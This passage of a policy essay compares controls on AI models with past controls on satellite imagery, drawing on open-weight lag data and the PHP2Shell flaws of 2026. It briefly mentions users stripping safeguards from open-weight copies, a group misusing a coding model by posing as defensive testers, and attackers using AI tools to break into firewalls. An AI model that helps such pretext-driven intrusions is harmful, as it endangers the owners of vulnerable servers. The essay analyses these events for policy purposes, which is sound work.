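Chinese developers can't replace the best AI chips as easily as Canada replaced an American spacecraft body, because very few companies can make such chips. But chips are easier to smuggle than satellites, and their owners can rent them out to distant customers.

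According to the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026), the same November rule formally removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights. American export rules therefore restrict the hardware for building a powerful model more clearly than they restrict the finished model.

The new rule has already had some commercial effect. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and to use foreign data centres mainly for running finished models. Data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customers the rule covers.

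## How AI models differ from satellites as things to control

Export rules on chips and orders to AI companies work only if the government can find the hardware or the company. The government may never find a copy of a downloaded model, whereas it can always find a satellite.

### Copying and recall

A satellite has a known owner, follows an orbit that hobbyists can track, and takes pictures only when its operator sends commands. Planet could therefore withhold pictures of the Middle East in March 2026 and reopen its archive in July. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do the same, because it can't delete the copies on other people's computers or know how many there are.

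People can copy both satellite images and AI models, but a copied image shows one place at one moment, and its owner still needs a satellite company to get the next one. Someone who copies a model's weights can keep getting answers to new questions for as long as they run the model, without going back to the developer.

Users can remove the developer's safeguards from their copies of open-weight models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, when a model runs on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse or check what the user wants it for.

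Some people still lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). At half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about ten AI chips with 150 gigabytes each. A state agency could buy those chips, but a small criminal group would probably rent them, and the data centre's owner could refuse to serve it.

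### Stale pictures and lasting abilities

A picture of a warship loses almost all its targeting value within days, according to the half-life formula for delayed images. Model weights downloaded in 2026, by contrast, will still be able to write the same attack code in 2030. That code becomes less useful to an attacker only as defenders fix the software it attacks.

Withholding a satellite image of a ship for a day helps protect the ship even if its crew doesn't know about the image, because the ship keeps moving. A vulnerable server stays vulnerable until someone updates it, so withholding an AI model for six months does little unless people use that time to fix vulnerable systems.

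### Intentions and actions

A company that sells satellite images knows which place a customer has ordered, so an order for a new picture of an air base is a clue to the buyer's purpose, even if the buyer lies about it. An AI developer can see much more of what its customers do with a hosted model, but may find their purpose harder to judge. A security researcher proving that a flaw is serious has to write working attack code, and so does a criminal. The Chinese group that misused Anthropic's coding model in 2025 took advantage of this similarity by claiming to do defensive testing.

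Models can also do part of the attacker's work. Someone with a picture of a base still needs a missile and a crew to fire it. A model can write the attack code, and an agent can run it, read the error messages and try again.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two releases, as yaroslavvb explains in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Semafor reported, give longer lags for particular skills.

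| Source | Skill tested | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | General ability, GLM-5.2 | June | 3.4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | August | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | October | 6 to 7 months |

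Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag in general ability at three months, so the gap isn't obviously closing. Public tests may also understate it, because developers can train their models on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open-weight models could now do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable.

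These lags are much shorter than those in satellite imagery. Foreign companies took seven to ten years to match American advances in optical resolution, at least twelve times as long as open-weight models take to catch up in cybersecurity.

### The falling cost of a fixed ability

The laws of optics set a minimum mirror width for satellite pictures of a given sharpness, no matter who builds the satellite or when. There is no known minimum amount of computing for a given AI ability, so better methods and cheaper chips can keep reducing the cost of reaching it.

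Suppose that cost falls by two-thirds each year:

cost = starting cost × (1/3)^years

If the cost of an AI ability fell by two-thirds each year, one that cost $100 million at first would cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $3.7 million after three. This rate is illustrative, and the real one probably differs between abilities. But at a similar rate, a government that had to deal with three or four developers at first would soon have to deal with dozens.

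Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI abilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also hinders beneficial uses. The cost of training the best models has been rising, though, so few companies can afford to be first. Governments can still regulate those few, but companies they haven't regulated will later be able to develop each ability they restrict.

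### How long defenders are exposed

A simple model shows when a restriction buys enough time. Let *L* be the number of months before hostile users get a comparable ability, and *T* the number of months defenders need to fix the weaknesses it can exploit:

exposed period = the larger of 0 and *T* − *L*

If a model is restricted for six months and defenders need nine months to finish their repairs, they are exposed for three months. If they can finish in five months, they aren't exposed at all. As long as the repairs take longer than the restriction lasts, finishing them a month sooner helps as much as restricting the model for a month longer.

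The formula depends on four assumptions:

- Defenders start work on the first day, with access to the restricted model or its findings.
- Attackers have nothing until *L* months have passed, and then have the full ability.
- All defenders finish at the same time.
- Every exposed month is equally dangerous.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of a serious memory flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, and every possible fix had drawbacks. The small security team, which made decisions by consensus, repeatedly started and stopped work on it.

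On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use a flaw to take over a server without logging in. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The flaw and a related one became known as PHP2Shell. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said AI had found the two flaws before attackers did.

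The developers released fixes on 21 October, 71 days after the report. By then, attackers had already started. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days earlier. Here *L* is the time that secrecy about the flaws bought, 67 days. The exposed period depends on what counts as finishing the repairs:

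| Repairs finished when | *T*, from 11 August | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|
| The developers released fixes | 71 days | 4 days |
| Researchers stopped finding related flaws | at least 104 days | at least 37 days |
| Every server had a fix | possibly never | no end in sight |

The second row uses 23 November, when *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a follow-up flaw. The third row is the hardest to achieve. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. Cisco researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get one (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

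The first assumption mostly held, since PHP's developers had AI tools early. They had scanned their code earlier in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which was closed to the public. They lacked people more than software, and AI also gave them extra work. Between July and mid-October the security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, *T* may grow as models improve.

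The second assumption failed. If closed models first became able to find these flaws in August, Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that open-weight models would follow in February or March 2027. But attackers were trying to exploit the flaws by October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that they either stole the details or found the flaws independently. More details leaked just before the release. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and the PHP Foundation accused another security firm, Chainguard, of distributing the fix early, which let attackers study it. Defenders may therefore have less time to fix a particular flaw than the lag between models suggests.

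The danger also changed from day to day. By 26 October one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but the only confirmed successes were on decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers generally had to adapt their code to each kind of system. Whittaker also credits the secrecy, which gave large web hosts time to prepare. In contrast, after a security company disclosed a WordPress flaw that July, tools for exploiting it were public within hours, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026).

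Reports of real break-ins followed within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. Two of the 24 appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream found signs that the attackers had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attack code as AI-assisted, but it is unclear which steps the models carried out or whether the attackers could have managed without them.

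In early December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. Many servers remain open to attack, so the harm could still grow.

### Restriction, adaptation or openness

Supporters of restriction say that if a model can help one person cause a disaster, screening out most bad users isn't enough, so governments should keep it from almost everyone. They often point to nuclear weapons as a precedent. But an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and were enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

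Satellite imagery required large mirrors and rockets, much as training AI models requires chips. American limits on image resolution held while only two or three companies could afford the mirrors and rockets. This supports restricting training chips and the few companies that use the most of them, but such restrictions don't help once someone has published a model's weights.

Restricting AI models would also require cooperation from China, where many of the leading open-weight models are developed. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two governments could work together against misuse of AI by groups such as terrorists. For satellite imagery, Canada agreed to controls comparable to American ones, but American sanctions on Chinese image sellers seem to have achieved little.

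Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between the first demonstration of an AI ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use that time to fix software or strengthen other defences. In 2025 Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that preparing in this way was more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

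The closest parallel in imagery is NOAA's temporary licence conditions, which gave the Defense Department up to three years to protect its secrets from new kinds of satellite image. Armies also learned to hide or move their equipment. They had years to adapt and could order their soldiers to do it, whereas nobody can order millions of website owners to update PHP.

Critics ask why society should adapt at the speed of AI companies if governments could agree to slow them down. They also worry that governments that let abilities spread now may be unable to change course later. Some defences take far longer to build than a software fix. If a country needs three years to prepare for a new biological threat and the lag is six months, it would be exposed for 30 months. In such cases, even supporters of adaptation may want restrictions that lengthen the lag.

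Supporters of open release emphasize how it helps defenders. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and a small web host can use it to check its own code without applying to an AI company. Governments also can't cut off that access overnight, the way the United States cut off Ukraine's access to satellite images in 2025 and access to Anthropic's models in 2026.

The history of satellite imagery is the best evidence for people who favor publishing model weights. Outsiders used commercial images to expose missile silos and investigate the Minab strike, while the known terrorist users had other ways to learn about their targets. But a picture can't carry out an attack, as an AI model might. Satellite companies could also stop supplying images if the harm turned out to be worse than expected, whereas a developer can't take back weights it has published.

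Withholding a model for even a few months can give developers enough time to write a fix. Advocates of openness can reply that a few months is all it gains if a competitor soon publishes a model that is just as good. But PHP's developers wrote their fix in 71 days once they treated the flaw as urgent, though many of the servers that need it still don't have it.
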